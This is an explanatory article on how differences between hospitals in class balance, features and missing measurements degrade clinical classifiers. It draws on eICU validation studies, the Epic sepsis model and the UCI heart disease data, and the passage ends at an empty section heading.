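# How differences between hospitals degrade a trained classifier: changed class balance, changed features and missing measurements

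## What changes when a classifier moves to another hospital

A clinical classifier is a statistical model that uses the measurements in a patient's record to estimate the probability that the patient has a disease or will later suffer an event such as death in hospital. Developers fit it to data from past patients whose outcomes they know. Textbook methods assume that future patients will come from the same population and that staff will record their data in the same way. These assumptions usually fail at a second hospital. Its patients may be older or more often ill, its doctors may order different tests, and the classifier often performs worse there. The source hospital is the one whose data trained the classifier, and the target hospital is the one where doctors want to use it.

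Kouw and Loog (2019), in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels*, illustrate the problem with a well-known heart disease dataset. Using only age and cholesterol, they fitted a straight line separating sick from healthy patients in Budapest (the source), then applied it to patients in Long Beach, California (the target). The Long Beach patients differed in age, and the line fitted them poorly. Domain adaptation, the subject of the review, means adjusting a classifier to a target hospital using its patients' features, usually without their outcomes.

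The general name for the mismatch between hospitals is dataset shift. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines it as any difference between the joint distribution of features and outcomes in training and the one in use. Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected six other names for the same idea. They also found contradictory published definitions of covariate shift, one kind of dataset shift, so readers need to check how each paper defines its terms.

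### Features, outcome and mask

Write X for a patient's features (age, blood pressure, type of chest pain and so on) and Y for the outcome, 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Write M for the missingness mask, a list of yes/no entries that marks which features the hospital recorded for that patient. Leave M aside for a moment. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the frequency of every combination of features and outcome among a hospital's patients, and it splits into two factors in two ways:

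P(X, Y) = P(Y) P(X | Y) = P(X) P(Y | X)

In the first split, P(Y) is the share of patients in each class, and P(X | Y) is the distribution of the features among the sick and among the healthy. In the second, P(X) is the distribution of the features over all patients, and P(Y | X) is the probability of disease given a patient's features, which is what a classifier estimates. Both products describe the same patients, and each classical shift is a change in one factor of one of these products.

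Prior shift, also known as label shift or prevalence shift, is a change in P(Y) while P(X | Y) stays the same. Referral is a typical cause. In an example from *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (Van Amsterdam, 2024), heart attacks make up a different share of the chest pain patients who see a general practitioner than of those who reach an acute cardiac centre. If a heart attack produces the same symptoms and electrocardiogram in both places, only P(Y) has changed. That assumption may not hold, since referral also tends to select the sicker patients.

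Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays the same. The usual example is a change in age mix. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) uses eICU, a database of more than 200,000 intensive care admissions at hospitals across the United States. The study trains a model at one demographically average hospital and evaluates it at others, including one with younger patients and one with older patients. The hospitals were chosen by demographics alone. A different age mix means that P(X) has changed, but P(Y | X) may have changed too, so a 70-year-old with the same vital signs may not face the same risk at each hospital.

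Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X), so that the same recorded features go with a different probability of the outcome. A change in coding practice can cause it abruptly. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, give the example of sepsis, which was redefined when the Sepsis-3 criteria replaced signs of inflammation with signs of organ dysfunction. A patient with the same measurements can count as septic under one definition and not under the other. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026), a paper on cancer recurrence, lists two sources of concept shift between centres: different standards of care, and prognostic factors, such as genomic alterations, that are missing from the dataset.

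The complete record includes a mask M, which marks the measurements that were recorded, and has the distribution P(X, Y) P(M | X, Y). *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) defines missingness shift as a change in P(M | X, Y) while P(X, Y) stays the same. Under this definition, two hospitals have the same mix of patients and diseases but differ in which measurements are missing from their records.

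Hospitals can differ in which test results are missing because of how they group tests for ordering. Laboratory systems let each hospital bundle tests that doctors then order together. *Characteristics of hospital differences in missing of clinical laboratory test results*, a study of a Japanese multi-hospital database, found that one hospital often bundled a liver test, alkaline phosphatase, with two other common liver tests, while a second hospital did not. The patterns of missing results for the three tests also differed greatly between the two hospitals. Bundling is a plausible reason, but the investigators lacked the data to measure its effect. Measurements can also be missing because a hospital shares only part of its records. *Data Stream and Hospital-Level Variation in Intensive Care Unit Vital-Sign Record Density* reports that eight of 68 hospitals in eICU had a median of fewer than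 12 nurse-charted heart rates per stay. This is so few that those hospitals probably supplied only part of their nursing data. Testing habits also change within hospitals over time. *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management* reports that lactate testing within 24 hours of suspected sepsis rose from 55.1% to 76.7% of patients in US hospitals between late 2013 and late 2017.

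Sometimes the data include no mask to show which values are missing. Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton worked with a regional healthcare provider whose records marked only 40.5% of 121,329 adults as vaccinated against COVID-19, although between 75.7% and 90.3% of adults in the region had received a dose. Many had been vaccinated at a pharmacy or a stadium, and the provider had no record of those doses. A blank entry could therefore mean either "unvaccinated" or "unknown".

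Zhou and colleagues prove that missingness shift reduces to covariate shift if the classifier also receives M, which marks the missing values, and if the gaps are random or depend only on features recorded for every patient. Without M, it is neither covariate shift nor prior shift. In a related result, Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* that, for models that use only the recorded values, a change in testing habits changes both the distribution of those values and the probability of the outcome given them. In intensive care records from one US hospital, they found that weekend patients who went on to do well had fewer kinds of laboratory test than similar weekday patients. The absence of a test is therefore likely to carry different information about survival on weekends than on weekdays.

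### Why the name depends on what stays fixed

The joint distribution of features X and diagnosis Y can be split as P(Y)P(X | Y) or P(X)P(Y | X), so changing a factor in one split usually changes the factors in the other. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 80% of patients with heart disease and 20% of patients without it have chest pain on exertion. At the source hospital, half the patients have heart disease, so half of all patients have the pain, and 0.40 / 0.50 = 80% of those have the disease. At the target hospital, P(X | Y) is the same but only 10% of patients have heart disease. Now 0.08 + 0.18 = 26% of patients have the pain, and 0.08 / 0.26, or about 31%, of those have the disease. Changing only P(Y) therefore changed both P(X) and P(Y | X).

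In the example, an analyst at the target hospital who has no outcomes yet sees only that 26% of patients have exertional pain, instead of 50%. Under prior shift, 10% of the patients have heart disease. Under covariate shift, P(Y | X) keeps its source values of 80% with pain and 20% without, so about 36% have heart disease. The features are identical in both cases, so the analyst cannot use them to tell which shift occurred. More generally, estimating the target's class balance from features alone is an ill-posed problem without an added assumption that restricts the possible joint distributions (Tasche, 2023).

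*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical pneumonia classifier whose only feature is cough. A patient with a cough is much more likely to have pneumonia during an epidemic than in an ordinary month. An analyst who assumes covariate shift keeps the probability of pneumonia given cough at its old value, and so underestimates the risk during the epidemic.

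The label shift and covariate shift assumptions can both hold under a new class balance in one case. If the features determine the outcome without error, P(Y | X) is always 0 or 1 and a new class balance cannot change it, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes. Hospital data almost never meet this condition.

Prior shift also changes P(Y | X), so concept shift is a useful diagnosis only where the change goes beyond what the new class balance would produce. Moreno-Torres and colleagues handle this overlap by giving concept shift two definitions. Where the outcome causes the features, they define it as a change in P(X | Y) with P(Y) fixed, as when a different scanner makes the same tumour look different. By Bayes' rule, such a change normally alters P(Y | X) too, so it also fits the simpler definition of concept shift as a change in P(Y | X).

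### Whether the outcome causes the features

Knowledge of causes can supply the missing assumption. A heart attack produces chest pain and changes in the electrocardiogram through physiological processes, which should not change just because one hospital admits more heart attacks than another. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) generalize this in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*. They assume that the mechanism that turns a cause into its effect contains no information about how common the cause is, so the mechanism and the cause's frequency can each change without the other.

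In most diagnoses, the outcome Y causes the features X, so P(X | Y) is the stable mechanism and prior shift is the natural assumption. In most prognoses, the features come first and help to cause the outcome, so P(Y | X) is the stable mechanism and covariate shift fits better. Storkey, in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), gives the example of predicting the risk of lung cancer in five years from present smoking habits. If a public smoking ban changes the distribution of habits, the risk for a person with given habits stays the same.

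Neither assumption fits the whole record in the heart disease data, because age and cholesterol come before the disease, while chest pain and exercise test results follow from it. Prognosis has a different problem, because treatment given after the measurements affects who later dies, and hospitals treat patients differently.

Researchers disagree about how often two factors change at once. In 2012 Moreno-Torres and colleagues left these cases out because they considered them rarer than pure shifts and, for the time being, impossible to solve. Butler and colleagues write that in healthcare joint shifts are more common than not. Neither group gives a count, but the hospital examples support the second view, because a referral system that raises the share of sick patients will often also change how sick they are. The pure shifts are still useful approximations because each can be corrected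 in a specific way.

### Measuring performance

A classifier outputs a probability for each patient, and hospital staff count a patient as positive if that probability is above a decision threshold. Suppose a hospital applies a classifier to 1,000 patients, of whom 300 have the disease.

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above threshold | 240 (true positives) | 70 (false positives) | 310 |
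| Below threshold | 60 (false negatives) | 630 (true negatives) | 690 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of sick patients who score above the threshold, 240 of 300, or 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients who score below it, 630 of 700, or 90%. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. The positive predictive value is the share of positives who have the disease, 240 of 310, or 77%, and the negative predictive value is the share of negatives who do not, 630 of 690, or 91%. The positives and the negatives each include both sick and healthy patients, so the predictive values depend on P(Y) even where sensitivity and specificity do not.

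Discrimination is a classifier's ability to rank sick patients above healthy ones. It is usually measured by the AUC, the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false positive rate across all thresholds. *Prognostic models for outcome prediction following in-hospital cardiac arrest using pre-arrest factors* describes the AUC as the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means it is perfect.

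Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. One in ten patients with a prediction of 10% should have the disease. Halving every prediction of a well-calibrated classifier makes the predicted risks half the observed frequencies but leaves the AUC, which measures discrimination, unchanged. Studies report calibration less often than discrimination, although *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) warns that poor calibration leads to systematic over- or undertreatment.

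The causal direction predicts whether discrimination or calibration will degrade. AUC, sensitivity and specificity depend on P(X | Y), so a pure prior shift leaves them unchanged but disrupts calibration. Calibration depends on P(Y | X), so a perfectly calibrated classifier stays calibrated under a pure covariate shift, provided the target patients fall within the range of the source patients, but its AUC can rise or fall. Van Amsterdam proves both results and concludes that if a classifier's AUC and calibration both hold steady at a new hospital, the two hospitals probably did not differ much, so the classifier was only weakly tested.

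Van Amsterdam examined 1,170 published validations of 342 cardiovascular models. The relative change in AUC varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, which is the predicted direction. However, only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models, and the data contained no usable measure of calibration. Systematic reviews also find that the sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic models vary with prevalence, which would not happen under pure prior shift.

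### The model families

Classifiers also differ in which factor they model. Discriminant analysis models P(X | Y), usually as a bell-shaped distribution for each class, and combines it with P(Y) through Bayes' rule. The linear version assumes the same spread for every class, which makes the boundary straight, while the quadratic version lets the spread differ. Logistic regression models P(Y | X) without modeling how the features vary. It multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability.

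Tree ensembles combine many decision trees, each of which sorts patients through a series of splits such as "older than 60". Random forests average trees that are grown independently, while gradient boosting adds trees one after another to reduce the remaining error. Neural networks pass the features through layers of simple units, each of which applies a non-linear function to a weighted sum of its inputs. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the prediction error, and a large enough network can approximate any continuous function. Tabular foundation models are neural networks pretrained on many tables, often synthetic ones. At prediction time, they take the source patients and their outcomes as part of their input and can classify new patients without further changes to their weights.

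## How much performance is lost at a new hospital

Results from classifiers already moved between hospitals give a rough idea of the performance loss to expect, even before anyone compares the two hospitals' data. Most of these results come from intensive care, where staff take many measurements and researchers can use two large US databases, eICU and MIMIC. MIMIC holds the records of a single hospital.

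*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the literature up to December 2023 on machine learning models that warn of death, sepsis, kidney injury or other acute deterioration in intensive care patients. Of the 572 studies found, only 84 (14.7%) included an external validation, a test on patients from a separate hospital that had supplied no training data. AUC was on average 0.037 lower at the new hospital than on source patients (95% credible interval 0.027 to 0.052). A model with an AUC of 0.85 at the source would fall to about 0.81, losing roughly a tenth of its advantage over chance.

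Individual results varied widely around this average. The AUC fell by more than 0.05 in 49.5% of cases and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%, with changes ranging from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391. The averaging method gives extreme results little weight, which probably helps explain why the average loss is below 0.05 even though almost half of the cases had a larger loss. A hospital planning to use a model trained elsewhere should therefore expect the AUC to fall by about 0.05 but allow for a much larger drop.

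This average mostly reflects moves among a few US datasets, because 70 of the 84 validated studies used MIMIC or eICU, and 36 used no other data. The reviewers also could not tell whether the handling of missing data affects the loss, because too few studies used the more careful methods to allow a comparison. Forty studies filled gaps with simple rules, such as repeating the last value or entering zero, and 22 did not state their method.

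All but two studies reported AUC. Between about half and two thirds also reported sensitivity, specificity or positive predictive value, but the reviewers could pool only the AUC. AUC alone can hide a serious failure. Rockenschaub and colleagues cite a 2019 public competition in sepsis prediction, in which AUC fell only mildly at a new hospital. The organizers also scored how useful and timely the warnings were, and on that measure the models scored worse at the new hospital than making no predictions would have.

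Two selection effects bias the measured loss in opposite directions. Where a study tried several algorithms, the reviewers took the one with the best result at the source. This inflates the source AUC, so part of the fall would probably have appeared even with new patients from the same hospital. However, developers who plan an external test may build more robust models, so the loss among the 488 untested models could be larger.

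### Moves between pairs of hospitals

The meta-analysis mixes many diseases and methods. In *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022) removed most of that variety by using the same simple type of model at the ten eICU hospitals with the most patient stays. At each hospital, they fitted a logistic regression to predict death in hospital from 14 features of the first 24 hours, including age, vital signs and laboratory results, and then tested it at the other hospitals. They used 1,631 stays from each hospital, so differences in sample size could not affect the results.

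The median AUC at the test hospital was 0.801, with the middle half of results between 0.777 and 0.832. The median change from the source hospital was only -0.018, with the middle half between -0.065 and +0.032, so AUC rose in more than a quarter of transfers. The change depended heavily on the source hospital. Models from hospital 73, the largest, where unusually few patients died, lost a median of 0.087 in AUC at other hospitals.

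Calibration suffered more consistently. Singh and colleagues measured it with the calibration slope. To calculate the slope, an analyst converts each predicted probability p into log-odds, log(p / (1 - p)), and fits a logistic regression of the actual outcomes on that single number:

actual log-odds = a + b × predicted log-odds

The slope is b, and its ideal value is 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. The median slope was 0.853, and the middle half of the results lay between 0.725 and 0.983. With a slope of 0.725 and a = 0, about 83% of patients with a predicted risk of 90% die, as do about 5.6% of those with a predicted risk of 2%. The error for low-risk patients may matter more in practice, because their risk is nearly three times the prediction and doctors may watch them less closely.

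A low slope usually comes from overfitting, in which the model has learned chance patterns in the source data. A weaker link between features and outcome at the target also lowers the slope. The overall level of the predictions depends on a as well, so a model with a slope of 1 can still overestimate every patient's risk.

Singh and colleagues also compared false negative rates (among patients who died, the share the model had classed as low risk). They put African American, Hispanic and Asian patients in one group and all others in a second. The two groups' rates differed by a median of about 9 percentage points, with the middle half of the results between 4.6 and 16.8, and neither group always had the higher rate. Some of this difference is probably due to chance, because at typical death rates 1,631 stays include only about 60 to 150 deaths, and one hospital had only 74 patients in the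 first group. But a hospital cannot rule out such gaps by checking the overall AUC and slope, because the gaps varied independently of both.

Pooling hospitals into four US regions shrank the median change in AUC to -0.001 and raised the median slope to 0.968, but a median gap of 4 points in false negative rates remained. The regional models also had 5,000 stays each instead of 1,631, so the larger sample may explain part of the improvement.

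An earlier eICU study found that pooled models perform fairly well at new hospitals. In *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018) trained one logistic regression on half of 46 hospitals and tested it on each of the others. Its AUC was 0.854 in cross-validation on the training hospitals and ranged from 0.688 to 0.933 at the new ones, with no consistent decline. The ratio of observed to predicted deaths ranged from 0.56 to 1.43, so at one extreme the model predicted almost twice as many deaths as occurred. Some hospitals had little more than 500 stays, so chance widened both ranges.

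Johnson and colleagues also tested whether a hospital would do better to train its own model. At hospital 73, the pooled model had an AUC of 0.849, while a local model started at 0.614 and had reached only 0.796 after 2,400 patients. The model trained on many hospitals therefore performed well at hospital 73, even though Singh and colleagues had found that models trained there performed poorly at other hospitals.

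How well a model transfers between two hospitals can depend on which one it was trained at, even when both are in the same city. *Data-driven prediction of continuous renal replacement therapy survival* (2024) concerns a slow form of dialysis for critically ill patients. A model trained at UCLA had an AUC of 0.835 on other UCLA patients and 0.633 at Cedars-Sinai. About 52% of cases were positive at both hospitals, so class balance cannot explain the drop. The developers saw the opposite when they moved a model from Cedars-Sinai to UCLA.

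### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals also buy ready-made classifiers, such as the sepsis model that the health-record company Epic Systems released in 2018 and hundreds of hospitals adopted. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. At the alert threshold studied, the model flagged 18% of hospitalizations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only about 12% of its alerts were correct.

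Part of that gap arose because the two sides measured different things, not because the model moved between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021) reports that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official US ones and discarded scores from after the clinician had acted. The university's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that in a later analysis, which kept only data from before any treatment or test for sepsis, the model did no better than chance. Much of its apparent accuracy had probably come from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

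Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses gradient boosting instead of logistic regression, and each hospital can tune it on data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it first.

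| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Version 2 beat version 1 at every site. On the same patients as version 2, version 1's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 between sites, even though they all used one definition of sepsis. Version 2 also varied between sites, despite local tuning. At Michigan, a threshold of 14 catches 60% of cases, and using Emory's threshold of 37 there would miss many more patients. The figures are also somewhat too favorable because the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Because every site had tuned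 the model, the study doesn't show how an untuned copy would perform.

Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 organizations still used version 1, while 95 organizations, with 731 hospitals, used version 2.

Some sepsis models perform well at new hospitals. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* (2025) reports that Valan and colleagues tested Sepsis Watch, a model developed by Duke University Hospital, on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments of a community health system. Another review, *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* (2026), describes the model's performance across health systems as strong and such results as uncommon.

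### Why AUC changes even when a model is correct

Version 2 of the Epic sepsis model had its highest AUC at MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital where half of all visits lasted about five hours or less, and its lowest at Michigan, a referral centre with sicker patients. Version 1 showed a similar pattern in a study of nine hospitals, doing worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (2023).

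This happens because AUC measures ranking, so it depends on how much patients differ in risk. In an invented example, a classifier gives every patient exactly the right probability. At the source hospital, half the patients have a 20% risk and half have a 40% risk. At the target, half have a 5% risk and half have a 55% risk. At both hospitals, 30% of patients are sick and the classifier is perfectly calibrated. Its AUC is 0.62 at the source and 0.80 at the target because the target's patients are easier to tell apart, not because the classifier has improved.

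Patient mix has just as large an effect within a single organization. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model, trained on local data, at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in the northeastern United States. For sepsis within the next eight hours, the model's AUC was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where almost everyone is very ill. Over whole visits the AUC was 0.89, but 68% of those visits were by emergency patients who went home without admission, most of them easy to recognize as low-risk. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the whole-visit AUC was only 0.75. A validation study can therefore report a considerably higher AUC if it includes patients whom nobody would suspect of having the disease.

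An unchanged AUC can be equally misleading. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* (Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg, 2016) simulated a logistic regression with one feature. When the target's patients were more alike, the AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.88 although the model was still correct. When the patients varied more but the feature's true coefficient was 2 instead of the model's 3, the AUC stayed at 0.92 because the wider spread offset the weaker effect. The calibration slope would have revealed the error, since it would have been about 0.67 (2/3) instead of 1.

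Nieboer and colleagues use a benchmark AUC to separate the effect of patient mix from the effect of errors in the model. For each target patient, the analyst draws an artificial outcome using the model's predicted probability, then calculates the AUC against these artificial outcomes. The benchmark is the average AUC over at least 100 repeated draws, and it is the AUC the model would have at the target if its predicted probabilities were correct. The gap between the source AUC and the benchmark reflects patient mix, and the gap between the benchmark and the observed AUC reflects errors in the model.

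They applied the method to a model that predicts death within six months of a brain injury. Its AUC was 0.71 in the source dataset and between 0.64 and 0.85 in 14 others. In one of these the AUC fell to 0.68, but the benchmark was 0.69, so patient mix accounted for most of the fall. In another the AUC rose to 0.72, but the model was still performing well below what its three features allowed. The benchmark there was 0.77, and refitting the same features on that dataset's own patients gave 0.79.

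An overconfident model spreads its predictions too widely, which makes the benchmark too high. In the simulation with the wrong coefficient, the benchmark was 0.96, although no model using that feature could have exceeded 0.92. The refitted model is therefore a useful second comparison, but it needs outcomes from the target and will look too good if the target has few patients. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (2026) points out that when choosing between two models, the one that loses more AUC in the move may still be the better choice if it started from a higher AUC.

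## Comparing two hospitals' data before using the classifier

Before running a classifier at the target hospital, an analyst can compare the two hospitals' class balance, missing rate for each feature, feature distributions, and units and definitions, in that order. Only the class balance comparison requires outcomes from the target hospital, since the others can be done with its patients' features and its documentation. Outcomes still make those other comparisons more informative, because the analyst can compare sick patients with sick patients and healthy patients with healthy patients.

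The heart disease data from Budapest and Long Beach mentioned earlier are a good worked example because they come from a set covering four centres that differ at every step of the comparison. Janosi, Steinbrunn and colleagues published the set as *Heart Disease* (1989) in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection of datasets. The patients came from the Cleveland Clinic, the Hungarian Institute of Cardiology in Budapest, university hospitals in Zurich and Basel, and the Veterans Affairs medical centre in Long Beach. A patient counts as having heart disease if an X-ray of the coronary arteries (angiography) shows at least one major vessel narrowed by more than half its diameter.

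Researchers normally use 13 features. Seven are age, sex, type of chest pain, resting blood pressure, cholesterol, fasting blood sugar and the resting electrocardiogram. Four come from an exercise test: the maximum heart rate, whether exercise brought on chest pain, and the depth and slope of the electrocardiogram's ST segment. The last two are the number of major vessels visible on a type of X-ray and the result of a thallium scan, which shows blood flow in the heart muscle. *Target contrastive pessimistic risk for robust domain adaptation* (Kouw and Loog, 2017) lists the number of patients in each class and the number of missing entries at each centre.

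| | Cleveland | Budapest | Switzerland | Long Beach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients without disease | 164 | 188 | 8 | 51 |
| Patients with disease | 139 | 106 | 115 | 149 |
| Share with disease | 45.9% | 36.1% | 93.5% | 74.5% |
| Missing entries | 6 | 782 | 273 | 698 |
| Share of all entries missing | 0.2% | 20% | 17% | 27% |

### Class balance

The share of patients with disease ranges from about a third in Budapest to more than nine in ten in Switzerland. A target hospital without recorded outcomes can estimate its own share by reviewing a random sample of charts. If 30 of 100 patients have the disease, the true share is probably between 21% and 39%. A sample of this size is enough to distinguish Budapest from Long Beach, but not from Cleveland. The sample has to come from the patients doctors will use the classifier on. Everyone in the Cleveland file had a referral for angiography,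 so Cleveland's share of 46% would be a poor guess for all patients who come to a clinic with chest pain.

With outcomes, the analyst can also check whether the sick patients are equally sick at each hospital. *Heart Disease Databases* (Aha, 1988), the documentation that accompanies the files, divides patients with disease into codes 1 to 4. At Cleveland, the number of patients with each code matches the number in the original study with one, two or three diseased vessels or disease of the left main artery. The share of sick patients above code 1 is 60% at Cleveland, 65% in Budapest, 58% in Switzerland and 62% at Long Beach. If the codes mean the same at all four, severity seems to differ much less between hospitals than the frequency of disease, as prior shift requires.

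The Swiss data include only eight patients without disease, which limits every later comparison. Classifying one of these patients differently changes the estimated specificity by 12.5 percentage points.

### Missing rate per feature

The overall missing rate is the number of missing entries divided by patients times features, for example 782 / (294 × 13) for Budapest. It doesn't show that a few features account for most of the gaps. The rates below come from counting the entries marked "?" in the files, which are available in Hugging Face's *Heart*, a copy of the data on a site for sharing datasets and models.

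| Missing | Cleveland | Budapest | Switzerland | Long Beach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of vessels | 1% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Thallium scan | 1% | 90% | 42% | 83% |
| Slope of the ST segment | 0% | 65% | 14% | 51% |
| Fasting blood sugar | 0% | 3% | 61% | 4% |

The three measurements missing most often in Budapest and at Long Beach are the number of vessels, the thallium scan and the slope, which account for 96% of all missing values in Budapest and 67% at Long Beach. In Switzerland, the top three are the number of vessels, the thallium scan and fasting blood sugar, which account for 90%. A classifier trained at Cleveland that relies on the number of vessels would have that measurement for only three patients in Budapest, five in Switzerland and two at Long Beach.

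The same patients can also be missing several related measurements. At Long Beach, 53 patients have neither a maximum heart rate nor an entry for chest pain during exercise, presumably because they never took the exercise test.

An analyst who has outcome data should also count missing values separately for patients with and without the disease. In Budapest, staff recorded the slope for 73 of the 106 patients with disease (69%) but for only 31 of the 188 without it (16%). Nearly all the patients without a recorded slope had no ST depression during exercise, so staff probably saw nothing to describe. A missing slope in Budapest therefore suggests that the patient does not have the disease. Cleveland staff recorded a slope for everyone, so a classifier trained there cannot have learned this association.

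All 123 Swiss patients have a cholesterol of 0, as do 49 patients at Long Beach, where one patient also has a resting blood pressure of 0. No living patient has these values, so they must be missing measurements entered as 0 instead of "?". Counting them raises the share of missing values from 17% to 25% in Switzerland and from 27% to 29% at Long Beach. Budapest has no such zeros and marks its 23 missing cholesterol values with "?". Anyone repeating the earlier example, in which a line based on age and cholesterol moved from Budapest to Long Beach, has to deal with the zeros first.

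Copies of a dataset can hide missing values that the original marks. OpenML, another dataset repository, has a copy of the Swiss file called *heart-switzerland*, which it credits to Pfisterer (2015). Its summary page lists no missing values, but fasting blood sugar, a yes/no feature, has three different values. The third is almost certainly the original "?" converted to a number. Aha's unprocessed files mark missing values with -9 instead. A simple check is to list the smallest, largest and most common value of every feature at each hospital and ask a clinician whether each is possible.

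### Distributions of the features

The next step is to compare each feature's average, spread and range. The average age was 48 for patients in Budapest and 55 for Swiss patients. The range matters because a classifier has to extrapolate for patients unlike any it was trained on. The oldest patient in Budapest was 66, and ten of the 123 Swiss patients were older.

Some differences in features follow from class balance alone. If P(X | Y) stays the same, the share of target patients with a given feature should be

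expected share = share with disease × rate among the sick + share without disease × rate among the healthy

where both rates come from the source hospital. At Cleveland, 75.5% of patients with disease and 23.8% of those without it have code 4 for chest pain. For Budapest, the expected share is therefore 0.361 × 75.5% + 0.639 × 23.8%, or 42%. The table compares such expectations with the actual shares for chest pain and for sex.

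| | Cleveland | Budapest | Switzerland | Long Beach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code 4 chest pain, actual | 48% | 42% | 80% | 66% |
| Code 4 chest pain, expected | | 42% | 72% | 62% |
| Women, actual | 32% | 28% | 8% | 3% |
| Women, expected | | 35% | 20% | 25% |

Class balance explains most of the change in chest pain. Budapest's rates within each class are also close to Cleveland's, at 78% of the sick and 21% of the healthy. Class balance doesn't explain the shortage of women, which at Long Beach is probably because the hospital treats veterans. Prior shift therefore reasonably describes the change in chest pain in these data, but not the changes in the whole record.

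Comparing features one at a time can miss changes in how they combine. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a distance between two samples that takes all features into account at once. It uses a kernel, a function K(a, b) that measures how alike two patients are. Kouw and Loog chose a radial kernel, which equals 1 for two identical patients and falls towards 0 as their features move apart. The discrepancy is then

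MMD = average K within the source + average K within the target - 2 × average K between source and target

(strictly, this is the square of the distance). If the two hospitals have the same kind of patients, a patient resembles those at the other hospital as much as those at their own, so the terms roughly cancel. Kouw and Loog obtained these values:

| | Budapest | Switzerland | Long Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
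| Cleveland | 0.0012 | 0.1602 | 0.0227 |
| Budapest | | 0.1384 | 0.0151 |
| Switzerland | | | 0.0804 |

An MMD value is hard to interpret by itself because it depends on the kernel width and the scale of the features, and it is slightly above zero even for two samples from the same hospital. A permutation test estimates how large a value chance alone would produce. The analyst pools the patients of both hospitals, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, computes the MMD, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If the real value exceeds 95% of the random ones, chance alone is an unlikely explanation. With many thousands of patients, however, even a trivial difference between the hospitals will exceed this threshold.

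By this measure, Switzerland is more than 100 times as far from Cleveland as Budapest is. The disguised cholesterol values could be responsible. Suppose that two hospitals differ only in the share of patients with a cholesterol of 0, which is p at one and q at the other. The formula then reduces to

MMD = (p - q)² × D

where D is the discrepancy between patients with and without the zero. Kouw and Loog do not state how they filled the gaps in the heart data, but in the other datasets in the same paper they used 0. If they did so here too, the shares of zeros are 0% at Cleveland, 8% in Budapest, 28% at Long Beach and 100% in Switzerland.

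The value for Cleveland and Switzerland gives D = 0.1602. The formula then predicts 0.136 for Budapest and Switzerland and 0.083 for Long Beach and Switzerland, close to the published 0.138 and 0.080. For Cleveland and Long Beach it predicts 0.013, against a published 0.023, so other differences matter more for that pair. But most of Switzerland's apparent distance from the other centres probably comes from a single unrecorded feature.

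The tiny MMD between Cleveland and Budapest, by contrast, understates the difference between their data. A fifth of Budapest's entries are missing, including nearly every vessel count, but the records can look much like Cleveland's once an analyst has filled the gaps with plausible numbers. Adding the missingness mask to the features before computing the MMD would reveal the difference in missing entries.

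### Units and definitions

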